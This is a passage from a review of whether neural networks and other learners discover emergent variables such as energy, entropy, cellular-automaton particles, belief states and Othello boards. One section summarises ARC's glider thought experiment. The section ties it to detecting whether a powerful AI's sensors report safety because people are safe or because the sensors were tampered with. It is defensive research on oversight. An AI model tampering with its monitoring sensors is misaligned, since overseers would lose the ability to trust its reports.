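If energy never changes, neither does its square, its logarithm or any other function of it. With several conserved quantities, any function that combines them is also conserved. When the oscillator's two frequencies are equal (here, both 1), it conserves both x y + p_x p_y and angular momentum, x p_y - y p_x, and either can serve as the third independent quantity. Liu and colleagues found that their formula search returned x y + p_x p_y only because it tried plus signs before minus signs.

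The training objective in *Prediction Is Not Physics* (2026) has one term that rewards a network for keeping its output constant along each trajectory, and another that stops it from giving the same output everywhere. These two terms alone do not favour the energy E over E². The output could even be a function of energy and still be uncorrelated with it. For example, if energies are spread evenly between 0 and 2, then (E − 1)² is conserved but has zero correlation with E.

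Researchers have tried several ways to narrow the choice. In *Distilling Freeform Natural Laws from Experimental Data* (2009), an influential early study, Schmidt and Lipson accepted a formula only if it correctly predicted how pairs of variables change relative to one another. This test rules out formulas that are constant only by coincidence, but E² passes whenever E does, because both have the same curves of constant value.

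*Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts* (2026) uses a stricter criterion from mechanics. Energy does more than stay constant, since its slope also determines the motion:

dz/dt = B ∇E,

where z is the state, ∇E lists the slopes of the energy in each direction and B is a fixed antisymmetric matrix. The slope of E² is 2E ∇E, which would make a pendulum with more energy move too fast, so no single B works for all trajectories. For a pendulum, this leaves only E, apart from a constant factor and an added constant. In practice the criterion mainly made the results more consistent between training runs, and conservation did most of the work.

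Even this criterion leaves some freedom if B also has to be learned. For the two-dimensional oscillator, any weighted sum a H_x + b H_y with nonzero weights gives the correct motion if we divide the x part of B by a and the y part by b. Chan, Lang and Jenner described the same continuous family of mixtures for the speed and temperature of a gear.

Physicists usually choose energy E over a function of it such as E² because energy is additive. The energy of two separate systems is the sum of their energies, which is not true of E². Liu and colleagues attribute this preference to Lev Landau, and their restriction on the three-body networks is a version of it. Additivity connects naturally to Wentworth's theory, which is about large systems with many distant parts, but a single pendulum has no parts to sum over.

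### Networks trained only to predict

Most of these methods directly reward a network for finding something constant, so they test whether conserved quantities are learnable but provide little evidence about whether other learners converge on them. *Hamilton-Jacobi Networks* (2026) comes closer to testing convergence. It trains an encoder as part of a network that predicts trajectories, and the encoder receives the time as well as the state. After a correction for arbitrary choices of coordinates, the latent variables for the median training trajectory deviated from exactly conserved quantities by 2 to 12% of the observed motion. An encoder that ignored the time would deviate by 100%. On one test set, the upper quartile of the deviation reached 88% for the worst combination of task and training run. The architecture makes conserved quantities easier to find, because an encoder that receives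 the time can subtract the motion and keep what stays fixed.

An ordinary predictor may encode a system's energy without using it. *The Objective Decides* (2026) fits a weighted sum of a network's activations to a known conserved quantity, then swaps that component between two inputs and measures how the output changes. For energy and angular momentum, the results of the two tests clearly differed, and the weighted sum could recover the quantity from networks that did not use it. The result for linear momentum was harder to interpret because linear momentum is a weighted sum of velocities, which overlaps with the output the network has to produce anyway.

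### Gases

All these systems have few moving parts, so a learner gains little by dropping the details. A gas is a better test. The obvious experiment would be to give a learner the positions and velocities of many particles, train it to predict the distant future, and check whether it finds energy, temperature or pressure. No published study seems to have done this.

Several papers come close to testing whether a learner can recover a macrovariable, but they supply the variable themselves. *Thermometry of one-dimensional Bose gases with neural networks* (2021) trained networks on simulated ultracold gases, using the true temperature as the label. *Variational Neural Networks for Observable Thermodynamics (V-NOTS)* (2025) models two gases separated by a piston and gives the network their temperatures as inputs. *Learning Macroscopic Dynamics without Reconstructing Microscopic States* (2026)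 starts from the full microstate, but the experimenter chooses which macroscopic quantities to predict. It avoids reconstruction because an autoencoder can fill its narrow layer with microscopic detail, as with the magnets.

The closest experiment recovered entropy. In *Deep learning of thermodynamic laws from microscopic dynamics*, Kuroyanagi and Yuge (2025) simulated 500 to 2,000 particles in an insulated two-dimensional box, where a piston repeatedly compressed the gas to half its volume and let it expand again. Each time the piston paused, they recorded five images in quick succession to capture the particles' positions and motion. They trained a network to decide which of two recordings from the same run came later.

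The network calculates one number for each recording and picks the recording with the higher number. Neither volume nor energy would work as that number, because the piston moves back and forth and the gas heats up and cools down with it. If the piston moves very slowly, the energy per particle u and the volume per particle v change in opposite directions, and u(v − b) stays the same, where b is a small correction for the size of the particles. Faster movement makes this product creep upwards. Its logarithm, multiplied by the number of particles N, is the entropy:

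S = N log[u(v − b)] + constant.

On new runs, the network put 95% of the pairs in the right order. For each N, its internal number was close to a straight-line function of S. When Kuroyanagi and Yuge repeated a run with different particle positions and velocities but the same energy, volume and number of particles, the internal number was nearly the same (R² = 0.995), so it retained almost no microscopic detail.

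The network's design and labels explain part of this success. Giving each state a single number forces the network to rank the states, and entropy is the textbook quantity for ordering them in time. But the square or the exponential of the entropy would rank them equally well, and the learned number was nearly additive although nothing required this. For composite images made from parts of two different states, the learned number was close to the weighted average of the two separate values (R² = 0.977). The straight line differed between values of N, probably because the network never had to compare gases with different numbers of particles.

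Counting methods are unlikely to work for larger systems. To find that 1,000 balls in a box conserve energy, AI Poincaré would have to distinguish a surface of 5,999 dimensions from a space of 6,000. Even for three bodies in a plane, its method of estimating dimension gave 12 instead of 11, although a newer method from Liu and colleagues, which uses the slopes of the learned quantities, gave the correct number. A learner with a narrow layer and a long prediction horizon would avoid this problem, because the experimenter could compare its few latent variables directly with the energy, the volume and the number of particles.

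## Cellular automata: detecting particles, domains and gliders

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update at once by the same rule, and each cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its neighbours. Its high-level variables are more like objects, with a position, a speed and a lifespan, than like energy or entropy, which each describe a whole system with a single number.

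In the simplest kind, the elementary cellular automaton, the cells form a single row and each is 0 or 1. A cell and its two neighbours can be in eight combinations, and a rule gives one output for each. The eight outputs, read as a binary number, give the rule its name. For rule 18 they are 00010010:

| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
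| Next state of centre | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

This table is the whole program, but from a random starting row, rule 18 produces defects that wander through a hidden regular background and vanish when two meet. Neither the background nor the defects appear in the table, so both are emergent variables. The experimenter knows the rule exactly and has a perfect record of every cell at every step, so any claim about these structures is easy to check.

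### Grouping pasts by their futures

Computational mechanics, a theory that the physicist James Crutchfield and others have developed since the late 1980s, offers a way to find such structures without specifying them in advance. Its central definition is the causal state. Two pasts belong to the same causal state if they predict the same distribution of futures:

P(future | past₁) = P(future | past₂).

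Take a sequence in which a 0 always follows a 1, while a fair coin decides what follows a 0. The pasts 0010 and 0100 differ, but both end in 0, so they predict the same futures. All pasts that end in 0 form one causal state, and all pasts that end in 1 form the other. An observer who remembers only the current state predicts as well as one who remembers the whole sequence. (Researchers have since looked for the closely related "belief states" inside transformers.)

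The causal states are the smallest summary of the past that loses no predictive power. *Automatic Filters for the Detection of Coherent Structure in Spatiotemporal Systems* (Shalizi, Haslinger and colleagues, 2005) explains that they are also unique, since any other summary that is equally small and predicts equally well only relabels them. Two learners that predict perfectly and store nothing unnecessary would therefore have to learn the same states, apart from labels. This is close to Wentworth's condition for a good summary, with the past as the region and the future as the distant variables. But here the future begins at the next step, so the summary must also keep short-lived details.

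Applying the definition to entire rows is hopeless, because a row of 100 cells has about 10³⁰ possible configurations and almost none would ever occur twice. The local version uses light cones instead. In an elementary automaton, influence spreads by at most one cell per step. A cell's past light cone contains everything that could have affected it: the cell itself, three cells one step earlier, five cells two steps earlier, and so on. Its future light cone contains the three cells it can affect at the next step, the five after that, and so on. The procedure then has five steps:

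1. Run the automaton and record the past and future cones of every cell, cut off at a fixed depth.
2. For each past cone, count how often each future cone follows it.
3. Take the past cones in random order and compare their distributions of futures with those of the existing groups. Put each cone in the first group from which it does not differ significantly, or start a new group if there is none.
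4. Label every cell with the group that its past cone belongs to. These groups are the estimated local causal states.
5. Find the labels that repeat regularly in space and time. They make up the background, or domain. A connected patch of other labels that persists from one step to the next is a particle.

The first four steps follow Shalizi and colleagues, who used cones three steps deep for most rules and a chi-squared test (which checks whether two sets of counts differ by more than chance). They then shaded each cell by how rare its label was, which made particles stand out as dark lines on a pale background. The fifth step comes from Rupe and Crutchfield (2018), in *Local Causal States and Discrete Coherent Structures*, who objected that shading alone cannot distinguish types of particle.

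### Rule 18 by hand

Under rule 18, a cell becomes 1 only if it is now 0 and exactly one of its neighbours is 1. Take a stretch of cells with a 0 at every other site and arbitrary values in between:

1 0 1 0 0 0 1

The first, third, fifth and seventh cells are free, and the other three are fixed at 0. At the next step, every free cell becomes 0, because both its neighbours are 0. Every fixed cell becomes 1 if exactly one of the free cells beside it is 1. The five inner cells are therefore

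0 0 1 0 1

and the two sets of sites have swapped roles. They swap again at every step, so the fixed 0s form a checkerboard in space and time. In a picture of the raw cells, this regularity is hard to see because many of the free cells are 0 as well.

The algorithm finds it by comparing futures. If the free cells behave like independent coin flips, then one step after a fixed 0, the three cells in its future cone are 0, coin flip, 0. One step after a free cell, they are coin flip, 0, coin flip. These distributions differ, so fixed and free cells get different labels. A free 0 and a free 1 get the same label. Each coin flip in a free cell's future depends on whether that cell matches another free cell outside its past cone, so the cell's own value gives no information about the result. Rupe and Crutchfield's program found exactly these two labels, arranged in a checkerboard.

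They used past cones eight steps deep, and a short calculation suggests why three would not be enough. A cone that contains only 0s could belong to either kind of site. At a depth of three steps, one in eight fixed cells and one in 16 free cells have such a cone. At eight steps, only one in 256 fixed cells and one in 512 free cells do.

Within a domain, the number of 0s between one 1 and the next is always odd. A defect is a place where this number is even, as in 11 or 1001, so the pattern shifts by one site. The random values on either side move the defect left or right. When two defects meet they annihilate, because two shifts of one site restore the original alignment. On a ring, the distances between successive 1s add up to the number of cells, and only defects contribute odd distances. A ring with an odd number of cells therefore has an odd number of defects, and the last one can vanish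 only if every 1 does.

The position of the fixed 0s is also close to a natural latent in the sense of Wentworth and Lorell. Given this position, the free cells in two distant patches of the same domain are independent, so mediation holds. Either patch alone is also enough to determine the position unless all its free cells are 0. For a patch of 20 cells, the probability of this is one in 1,024, so redundancy holds approximately.

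The free values do not last in any usable form. After 2ᵏ steps, the value at a free site depends on whether the cells 2ᵏ sites to its left and right started with different values. A small patch contains at most one of these cells, so it gives no information about the result. As in the cold magnet, only one bit survives at long range.

### Rules 54 and 110

Rule 54 has a richer set of particles, with four kinds. Its background alternates between rows of repeated 0001 and rows of repeated 1110, with a sideways shift, and returns to its starting position after four steps. Rupe and Crutchfield's method assigned the background eight labels, one for each site of each pattern. The α particle stays in place and is easy to see. The γ⁺ and γ⁻ particles move right and left and are hard to see, because each is only a slip between the two background patterns. When γ⁺ and γ⁻ collide, they form the fourth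 particle, β. Some of the γ labels reappear inside β in their original arrangement, so Rupe and Crutchfield concluded that β is a bound state of γ⁺ and γ⁻.

Rule 110 has a background that repeats every 14 cells and every seven steps, and the method gave this background 14 labels. The rule's particles can be more than 20 cells wide. Rule 110 is the only elementary rule proven capable of universal computation, meaning that it can run any program given a suitable starting row. The computer in the proof consists entirely of particles and their collisions, so a description of the particles is enough to follow the computation, at least for the starting rows used in the proof.

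### Checks against older methods

The correct answers for these experiments came from a method Crutchfield and Hanson developed in the early 1990s, which starts from the rule instead of the data. They defined a domain as a set of rows that the rule turns back into the same set after a fixed number of steps. A finite-state machine, a diagram of which symbols may follow which, can describe such a set. For rule 18, the machine alternates between a state that must produce a 0 and one that may produce either a 0 or a 1. A computer can apply the rule to the machine, and so to all its rows at once, and prove that the result is the same machine. A second machine then scans each row and marks the cells that break the pattern.

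Rupe and Crutchfield started the automata from rows in every domain the older method had found. The local causal states repeated with the same periods in space and time as those domains, although the program had received only the cells and the speed at which influence spreads.

The match for particles was close but not exact. For rule 54, the older filter scanned from left to right and marked only about half the width of each particle, while the causal states covered all of it. For rule 18, the older filter let a defect grow to any width in one step, which light cones don't allow, because the run of 0s inside the defect can have any even length. After Rupe and Crutchfield imposed the same speed limit on the older filter, the two methods agreed well, but the comparison was visual, with no numerical score. Removing the background labels from rule 18 left other labels as well as the defects,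 so they had to pick out the localized, persistent ones separately. They left the cause of the extra labels to later work.

Both methods treat an object as a departure from a repeating background, so they are not fully independent. Shalizi and colleagues also tried a filter without that assumption. They changed a small patch of cells, ran the automaton forward and measured how far the change spread. Particles in rules 54 and 110 stood out again, because disturbing a particle changes much of what follows, while a change to the background soon disappears or stays confined. Yet for rule 110, the cell-by-cell correlation between this perturbation map and the causal-state map was only 0.014. In rule 146, the boundaries between domains had high values on the causal-state map but low values on the perturbation map, because activity inside the domains determines how the boundaries move. The filters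 therefore agree on where the structures are but not on how prominent each one is.

Shalizi and colleagues compared causal states with an order parameter, a standard tool in physics, on a two-dimensional cyclic automaton with four colours. In this automaton, a cell advances to the next colour when at least two of its neighbours already have it, and the grid fills with rotating spirals. They built the order parameter by hand, much as a physicist would for a magnet. Both the order parameter and the causal states picked out the centres of the spirals and the boundaries between them.

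Failing to find structure is weaker evidence than finding it. The disturbance filter showed rule 22 as almost uniformly chaotic, without separate objects. Crutchfield and Carl McTague later found a hidden background that repeats every four cells and every four steps. When Rupe and Crutchfield started the automaton in that background, causal states with past cones ten steps deep showed the pattern clearly.

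These automata suit the method well because their cells have few possible values, so identical light cones recur often. In a fluid, where every measurement is a real number, no cone repeats exactly, so the program must first group similar cones. *A Physics-Based Approach to Unsupervised Discovery of Coherent Structures in Spatiotemporal Systems* (2017) outlined a plan to extend the particle analysis to simple fluid flows and then to climate data. It mentions that other groups had already applied local causal states to both, but with less detailed ways of identifying structures.

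### Networks that learn the Game of Life

Most work with neural networks has used a different automaton, the Game of Life, which John Conway introduced in 1970. Its cells lie on a two-dimensional grid, and each has eight neighbours. A live cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. The best-known emergent object is the glider, a pattern of five live cells that reappears after four steps, shifted one cell diagonally.

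In early work, networks had trouble learning even the rule. Springer and Kenyon (2020), in *It's Hard For Neural Networks to Learn the Game of Life*, showed that a small convolutional network with 25 hand-set weights could compute one step perfectly. They then trained 64 networks of the same design from random weights on a million examples each, and only about 5% learned the rule. Networks with three times as many filters succeeded more than half the time. When predicting three or more steps at once, networks with even 24 times as many filters did not succeed more than half the time. As with the vortices in the XY model, a network can represent a solution that training rarely finds.

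Later networks learned the rule much more reliably. In *LifeGPT*, Berkovich and Buehler (2024) trained a transformer on 10,000 random 32 × 32 grids and their successors. Its predictions became almost perfect, although on one starting pattern, the r-pentomino, one early wrong cell made the rest of the run wrong. When about half the cells in every training grid were alive, accuracy on sparser grids sometimes fell below 80%. Training on grids of all densities fixed this. *The Geometry of Logic* (2026) cites a newer convolutional network, by Ahmed and Davis, that learned the rule in all 128 of its training runs.

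Guo and Liu (2026), in *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?*, set a stricter test, in which a network was given eight frames of an 8 × 8 grid and had to predict the next eight without an error in any of the 512 cells. On the Game of Life, a standard convolutional network and several transformers passed every time. Another transformer passed only 39% of the time because it numbered the cells in a single line, which obscured which cells were neighbours across the edges of the wrap-around grid. Numbering them by row and column raised its pass rate to 100%.

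Unfamiliar rules, which the networks had to infer from the eight frames, were much harder. The convolutional network predicted 96.3% of cells correctly but completed only 18.9% of the sequences. Guo and Liu largely solved this problem by making it easier for a network to link each neighbourhood to what followed it. One of their transformers, with only 2,600 parameters, then completed every sequence.

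All these results concern the rule, which the programmer built in. No published study seems to have tested whether a network trained on the Game of Life represents gliders. The few descriptions of these networks' internals also concern the rule. In *Transformer neural net learns to run Conway's Game of Life*, the pseudonymous montebicyclelo wrote that the attention in one such transformer had learned to gather each cell's 3 × 3 neighbourhood. In *Differentiable Logic Cellular Automata* (2025), a circuit of logic gates learns the rule with one bit of state per cell and input only from nearby cells. A circuit that has learned the rule correctly will produce gliders, but it has nowhere to record that a glider is present.

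A search inside the existing networks might well find nothing. As with a network that predicts ten balls one second ahead, this would be only weak evidence against the hypothesis, because the 3 × 3 neighbourhoods are enough to compute the next step exactly. A glider moves only two cells over Guo and Liu's eight predicted frames. Guo and Liu also trained networks on frames four steps apart, the time a glider takes to repeat its shape, and these failed on most grids. But random 8 × 8 grids seldom contain an undisturbed glider, so representing gliders would hardly have helped. A fairer test would require predictions far ahead from only a few visible cells, with too little computing power to simulate the whole grid.

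### Two sensors and a glider

*Finding gliders in the game of life*, by the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a thought experiment about such a world, where few cells are visible. Scientists who do not know the rule observe the grid through two sensors, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each sensor fires when its cell is alive, which happens on 0.1% of time steps. By chance, B should fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.0001% of steps. The scientists see this on 0.01% of steps, a hundred times as often, so they guess that something travels from A to B and call it a glider.

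They then train a model to generate realistic sensor readings. Suppose it does so by filling a grid with random cells, simulating every cell and reporting two of them. It reproduces the correlation perfectly, but none of its variables stands for a glider. ARC therefore looks for gliders in the explanation of the correlation. Assuming that all cells are independent can't explain it, because the sensors would then be independent too. A better explanation is that the random starting grid sometimes contains the five cells of a glider, that the path ahead is often clear, and that the rule then carries the glider past A and, 100 steps later, past B. ARC roughly estimates that this happens on 0.004% of steps, which is below the observed rate but 40 times the rate expected by chance.

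This explanation can also be used to detect gliders. The next time B fires 100 steps after A, we can check whether the five cells appeared and the path was clear. If so, a glider caused the pattern. ARC wants to automate this fully because its real concern is a powerful AI system whose sensors indicate that people are safe. The same method might show whether the sensors indicate this because people are safe or because somebody tampered with them.

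The difficulty comes from gliders made in unusual ways. A glider gun is a pattern of live cells that emits a steady stream of gliders. If a gun forms by chance and fires past both sensors, real gliders cause the readings. But the explanation began with a glider in the random starting grid, so the detector would report an anomaly. The scientists may have no examples of guns to correct it with.

ARC's proposed remedy is to look for the latest common cause of the two firings. The gun is a common cause, but the glider passing A is a later one. The detector would consider explanations that account for three things: the correlation in the training data, A firing in the new case and B firing in the new case. Explaining the correlation should require the general claim that a glider at A with a clear path reaches B. Explaining why B fired should require the fact that there was such a glider this time.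 Together they cover the new case, wherever the glider came from. ARC lists the verdicts it would expect if this worked:

| What happened | Caused by a glider? |
| --- | --- |
| One glider passed A and another passed B | No |
| A glider hit debris and began to break up, then hit more debris that restored it | Probably not |
| A glider gun produced the glider | Hopefully yes |
| Special machinery cleared debris from the glider's path | Hopefully yes |

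ARC is not sure that it would work. A correlation is a property of many cases, so it is unclear what it means to explain one in a single case. The detector could also reject every new case, because each has some rare feature, such as a particular arrangement of distant cells. One can split the explanation into a version for grids with that feature and a version for grids without it. Dropping the first version leaves an explanation that still explains almost all of the training data but not the new case. ARC hopes to prevent this by requiring any argument that never uses the feature to apply whether or not the feature is present.

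Local causal states would handle the gun differently, because they group pasts by the futures they predict and ignore how things arose. A glider from a gun and one from random debris would get the same labels if the future cones were too short to include the next glider in the stream. ARC's definition deliberately makes some facts about origin matter. Under that definition, an atom-for-atom copy of a strawberry is not a strawberry, because the copying machine is not the usual reason the properties of strawberries occur together.

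The observer may also have no concept of a glider gun. *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, an earlier post that its author has marked as obsolete, describes an observer who sees only the number of live cells in each large block of the grid and has three concepts: stable regions, random "soup" and gliders. To this observer, a glider gun is just more soup, so a forecast that a billion gliders will emerge from it seems practically impossible. A machine that simulates every cell would make that forecast correctly. The observer and the machine could agree on every individual glider and still have no shared concept for what produces them.

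## Sequences with a hidden state: belief states, board games and orbits

Nobody seems to have searched a network trained on the Game of Life for gliders, but researchers have searched transformers trained on other simulated worlds in a similar way. In these experiments, a program with a changing internal state emits a sequence of symbols, and the transformer learns only to predict the next symbol. The experimenter, who knows the program's state at every step, then looks for that state inside the network.

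### Beliefs about a hidden state

A hidden Markov process moves at random between a few hidden states and emits a symbol with each move. A simple one emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, and starts again. Its hidden states are "0 next", "1 next" and "random next". An observer who knows the process but starts reading in the middle of the sequence cannot see the current state, but can correctly calculate the probability of each state from all the symbols read so far. The belief state is the list of these probabilities. The hidden state is a planted variable, while the belief state is emergent because the program that generates the symbols never calculates it.

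Bayes' rule gives the new belief after a symbol x:

b′ⱼ = Σᵢ bᵢ P(x, j | i) / P(x),

where bᵢ is the old belief in state i, and P(x, j | i) is the probability that a process in state i emits x and moves to state j. Suppose the observer starts with a belief of 1/3 in each state and reads a 0. The state "0 next" always emits 0 and then moves to "1 next", which contributes 1/3. The state "random next" emits 0 half the time and moves to "0 next", which contributes 1/6. The state "1 next" cannot emit 0. Dividing by the total of 1/2 leaves a belief of 2/3 in "1 next" and 1/3 in "0 next".

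| Symbols so far | "0 next" | "1 next" | "Random next" | Chance that the next symbol is 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The next symbol is equally uncertain after 01 and after 10, but the symbol after that is certainly 0 in the first case and is 1 with probability 3/4 in the second. A belief state therefore contains more than a prediction of the next symbol. The belief states that keep recurring correspond to the causal states that Crutchfield and others used to find particles in cellular automata.

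*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a transformer contains these beliefs. Its main process, Mess3, has three hidden states and emits the letters A, B and C. Each letter makes one state more likely but not certain. If the three states start out equally likely, an A changes their probabilities to 85%, 7.5% and 7.5%, and a B after that changes them to about 36%, 59% and 5%. The reachable beliefs form a fractal when plotted as points in a triangle with a corner for each state.

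The transformer was tiny, with four layers and 64 activations per layer at each position in the sequence. Shai and colleagues fitted the three probabilities to the final layer's activations a with ordinary linear regression,

b ≈ Wa + c,

and the fitted points reproduced the fractal. The mean squared error was about 0.0004, which corresponds to a typical error of around two percentage points. The pattern emerged gradually during training. It also held up when they fitted the regression on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, all the fitted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the regression could not have produced the fractal from arbitrary activations.

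The fractal is striking, but Mess3 is a weak test of whether the network stores more than its next prediction. From the process's transition probabilities, the chance that the next letter is A works out at

P(A) = 0.114 + 0.659 b₁,

where b₁ is the belief in the first state. The other two letters follow the same pattern. Anyone who has the correct next-letter probabilities can therefore calculate the belief with a weighted sum.

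A second process separates belief states from next-bit predictions, because many of its 36 belief states give the same prediction. It emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ. Distances between beliefs in the fitted representation closely matched the true distances (R² = 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect match), but they matched the distances between next-bit predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The beliefs could be read only from all the layers together, not from any one layer. Using all the layers gives the regression several times as many inputs, and Shai and colleagues show their held-out and shuffling checks only for Mess3.

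They also note that someone had hand-built a transformer that solves this second task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. The task therefore doesn't require a linear representation, though training tends to produce one. Another researcher found the same geometry in recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one symbol at a time and keeps a running summary. This is some evidence that different designs converge, although the processes had only three to five hidden states.

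### Belief states in large language models

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models use the beliefs they contain, which Shai and colleagues did not test for their network. They took six pretrained models of roughly two to nine billion parameters and, with no further training, gave each one a 20,000-letter prompt from each of 40 hidden Markov processes. They had designed 30 of the processes themselves, so those 30 are unlikely to have appeared in the models' training data.

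Predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. A linear probe fitted to 1,000 of the last 5,000 positions recovered the belief states at the other 4,000. The best R² for each combination of model and process was between 0.83 and 0.99. Balcells and colleagues then changed only the part of the activations that the probe had identified. Predictions stayed about as good when the new values matched the true belief state, but became much worse when they matched an unrelated one.

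The models' own predictions were less impressive. In each of the four families of processes, the largest model typically predicted about as well as a method that knows the process but uses only the last three to five letters. In a separate check, Balcells and colleagues decoded predictions directly from individual layers and found that the activations contained more information than the output used. They chose processes that the models could predict well, so the results don't show how often belief states appear when prediction is poor.

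Other follow-ups extend the theory. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) replaces the belief state with a more general predictive vector, defined so that contexts with nearby vectors lead to similar predictions. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) considers several agents that exchange information and derives each agent's belief state as a component of the belief state of the whole system.

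### Othello: black and white, or mine and yours

In a board game, the position is the hidden state, and the list of moves determines it completely. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, called Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of Othello made up of random legal moves. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The network received only the names of the squares in the order of play, with no information about the board, the colours or the rules.

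The model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorizing the training games cannot explain this. Li and colleagues also removed all games that began with one particular move, out of the four possible openings, from the training data, and the error rate on all games was still 0.02%.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares, not much better than the 27% for linear probes trained on a network with random weights. Nonlinear probes, small networks with one hidden layer, were wrong on only 1.7%. They concluded that the network represented the board in an essentially nonlinear way.

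Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed the labels instead of the probe. They called each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. These are the best accuracies for the same network:

| Labels | Probe | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 75.0% |
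| Black, white, empty | Nonlinear | 98.7% |
| Mine, yours, empty | Linear | 99.6% |

Simple arithmetic explains the gap. Write a disc's colour as +1 for black and −1 for white, and the turn as +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. Then

colour = owner × turn,

where the owner is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". No weighted sum can calculate this product, just as principal component analysis could not form the Polyakov loop from its factors. Averaged over a full game, about 53% of squares are occupied. A probe that knew exactly which squares were occupied and guessed every colour at random would therefore score about 73%, so the black-and-white linear probe had learned almost nothing about colour.

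The network's coordinates, mine and yours, are arguably better than the programmer's black and white, because the rule for a legal move then has one version instead of one for each player. An experimenter who had tried only linear probes for black and white would have reported a failure, even though the network represented the whole board. The experimenter's coordinates are therefore one candidate among several.

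Both groups also checked whether the network uses the board. Li and colleagues altered the activations until their probe classified one disc as the opposite colour, then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. They found an average of 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. The average with the intervention was 0.06 on boards that no legal game could reach. Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by adding a single vector at each layer, with an average of 0.10 errors for changing a disc's owner and 0.02 for removing a disc.

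Part of the board is easy to guess from the moves, because many discs never change colour. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore compares the probe with a baseline that assumes no disc ever flips. The linear probe that labels discs as "mine" or "yours" closed 92% of the gap between this baseline and perfect accuracy, so it recovers the effect of the flips. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises earlier work that also found a linear representation of the board in much smaller networks, even with one layer and one attention head.

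The network relies on more than the board. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. With few empty squares left, simpler clues may be enough to identify the legal moves.

Othello also shows how a network can represent a hidden state with a huge number of possible values. A full belief state would need a separate probability for every possible board, which is far more numbers than the 512 activations in each of the network's layers. Describing each of the 64 squares separately takes only a few directions per square. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) looks for an even more compact description, because 64 independent probes don't separate the concept of a square from the concept of a colour.

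### Orbits and the inductive-bias test

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) studies planetary orbits, which people could predict using Johannes Kepler's ellipses before Isaac Newton explained them with a law of force. Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer to predict the next position. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol.

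The network's predictions had an R² above 0.9999. One step ahead, their squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of repeating the last position. To find out whether the network had also learned Newton's mechanics, the researchers devised an inductive-bias test instead of probing its activations. The test examines how a network generalises when it learns something new from a few examples.

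The test is easiest to follow for a walker on a line of up to five positions, which one of the researchers compares to a frog on a row of lily pads, according to MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*. The training sequences list the moves: left, right or stay. The test has four steps:

1. Give every position an arbitrary label, 0 or 1.
2. Continue training the network on 100 move sequences, each with the label of the position where it ends.
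3. Record the labels that the network predicts for new sequences.
4. Repeat with 100 different labellings, starting from the original network each time.

If the network generalises by position, two sequences that end in the same place should always get the same label ("respecting state"). Two that end in different places should often get different ones ("distinguishing state"). Vafa and colleagues scaled both scores so that 0 means uninformative and 1 perfect. They ran the same test on Othello, with whole boards in place of positions:

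| World and network | Respecting state | Distinguishing state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five positions, untrained transformer | 0.27 | 0.74 |
| Five positions, trained transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Five positions, trained recurrent network (LSTM) | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Othello, untrained transformer | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Othello, trained transformer | 0.70 | 0.62 |

All the trained networks almost always predicted legal moves. On the line, scores were high with two positions and fell as the number of positions rose, and the transformer did worse than every recurrent or related design. Teoh, Tomar and Ahn (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, offer a plausible reason for the transformer's lower scores. A recurrent network must compress the past into a running summary, whereas a transformer has access to the whole sequence at every step, so next-symbol prediction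 does not inherently favor a compact state. They add a second objective, predicting the network's own next internal state, and report more compact representations and better planning.

For the orbits, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, and the new labels were simple functions of these numbers. The transformer often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar states.

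Vafa and colleagues also trained the model further to predict forces. They gave it the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits of the solar system's eight planets, and it predicted the rest poorly. In a larger experiment with about 10,000 systems, they used a program to search for formulas that fit the predicted force strengths. On five samples it returned five absurd laws, such as F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), where m₁ is one of the masses. When the predictions came from a simple method that received the true state, the search returned Newton's law every time.

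Three language models from the first half of 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) were given a related task. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the force strength at ten of them, without being told that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. Within one system the answer is a constant divided by the squared distance, so the task is not hard for someone who thinks of gravity. But these models are far behind those of late 2026, and the experiment covered only five solar systems.

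### Objections and retrained networks

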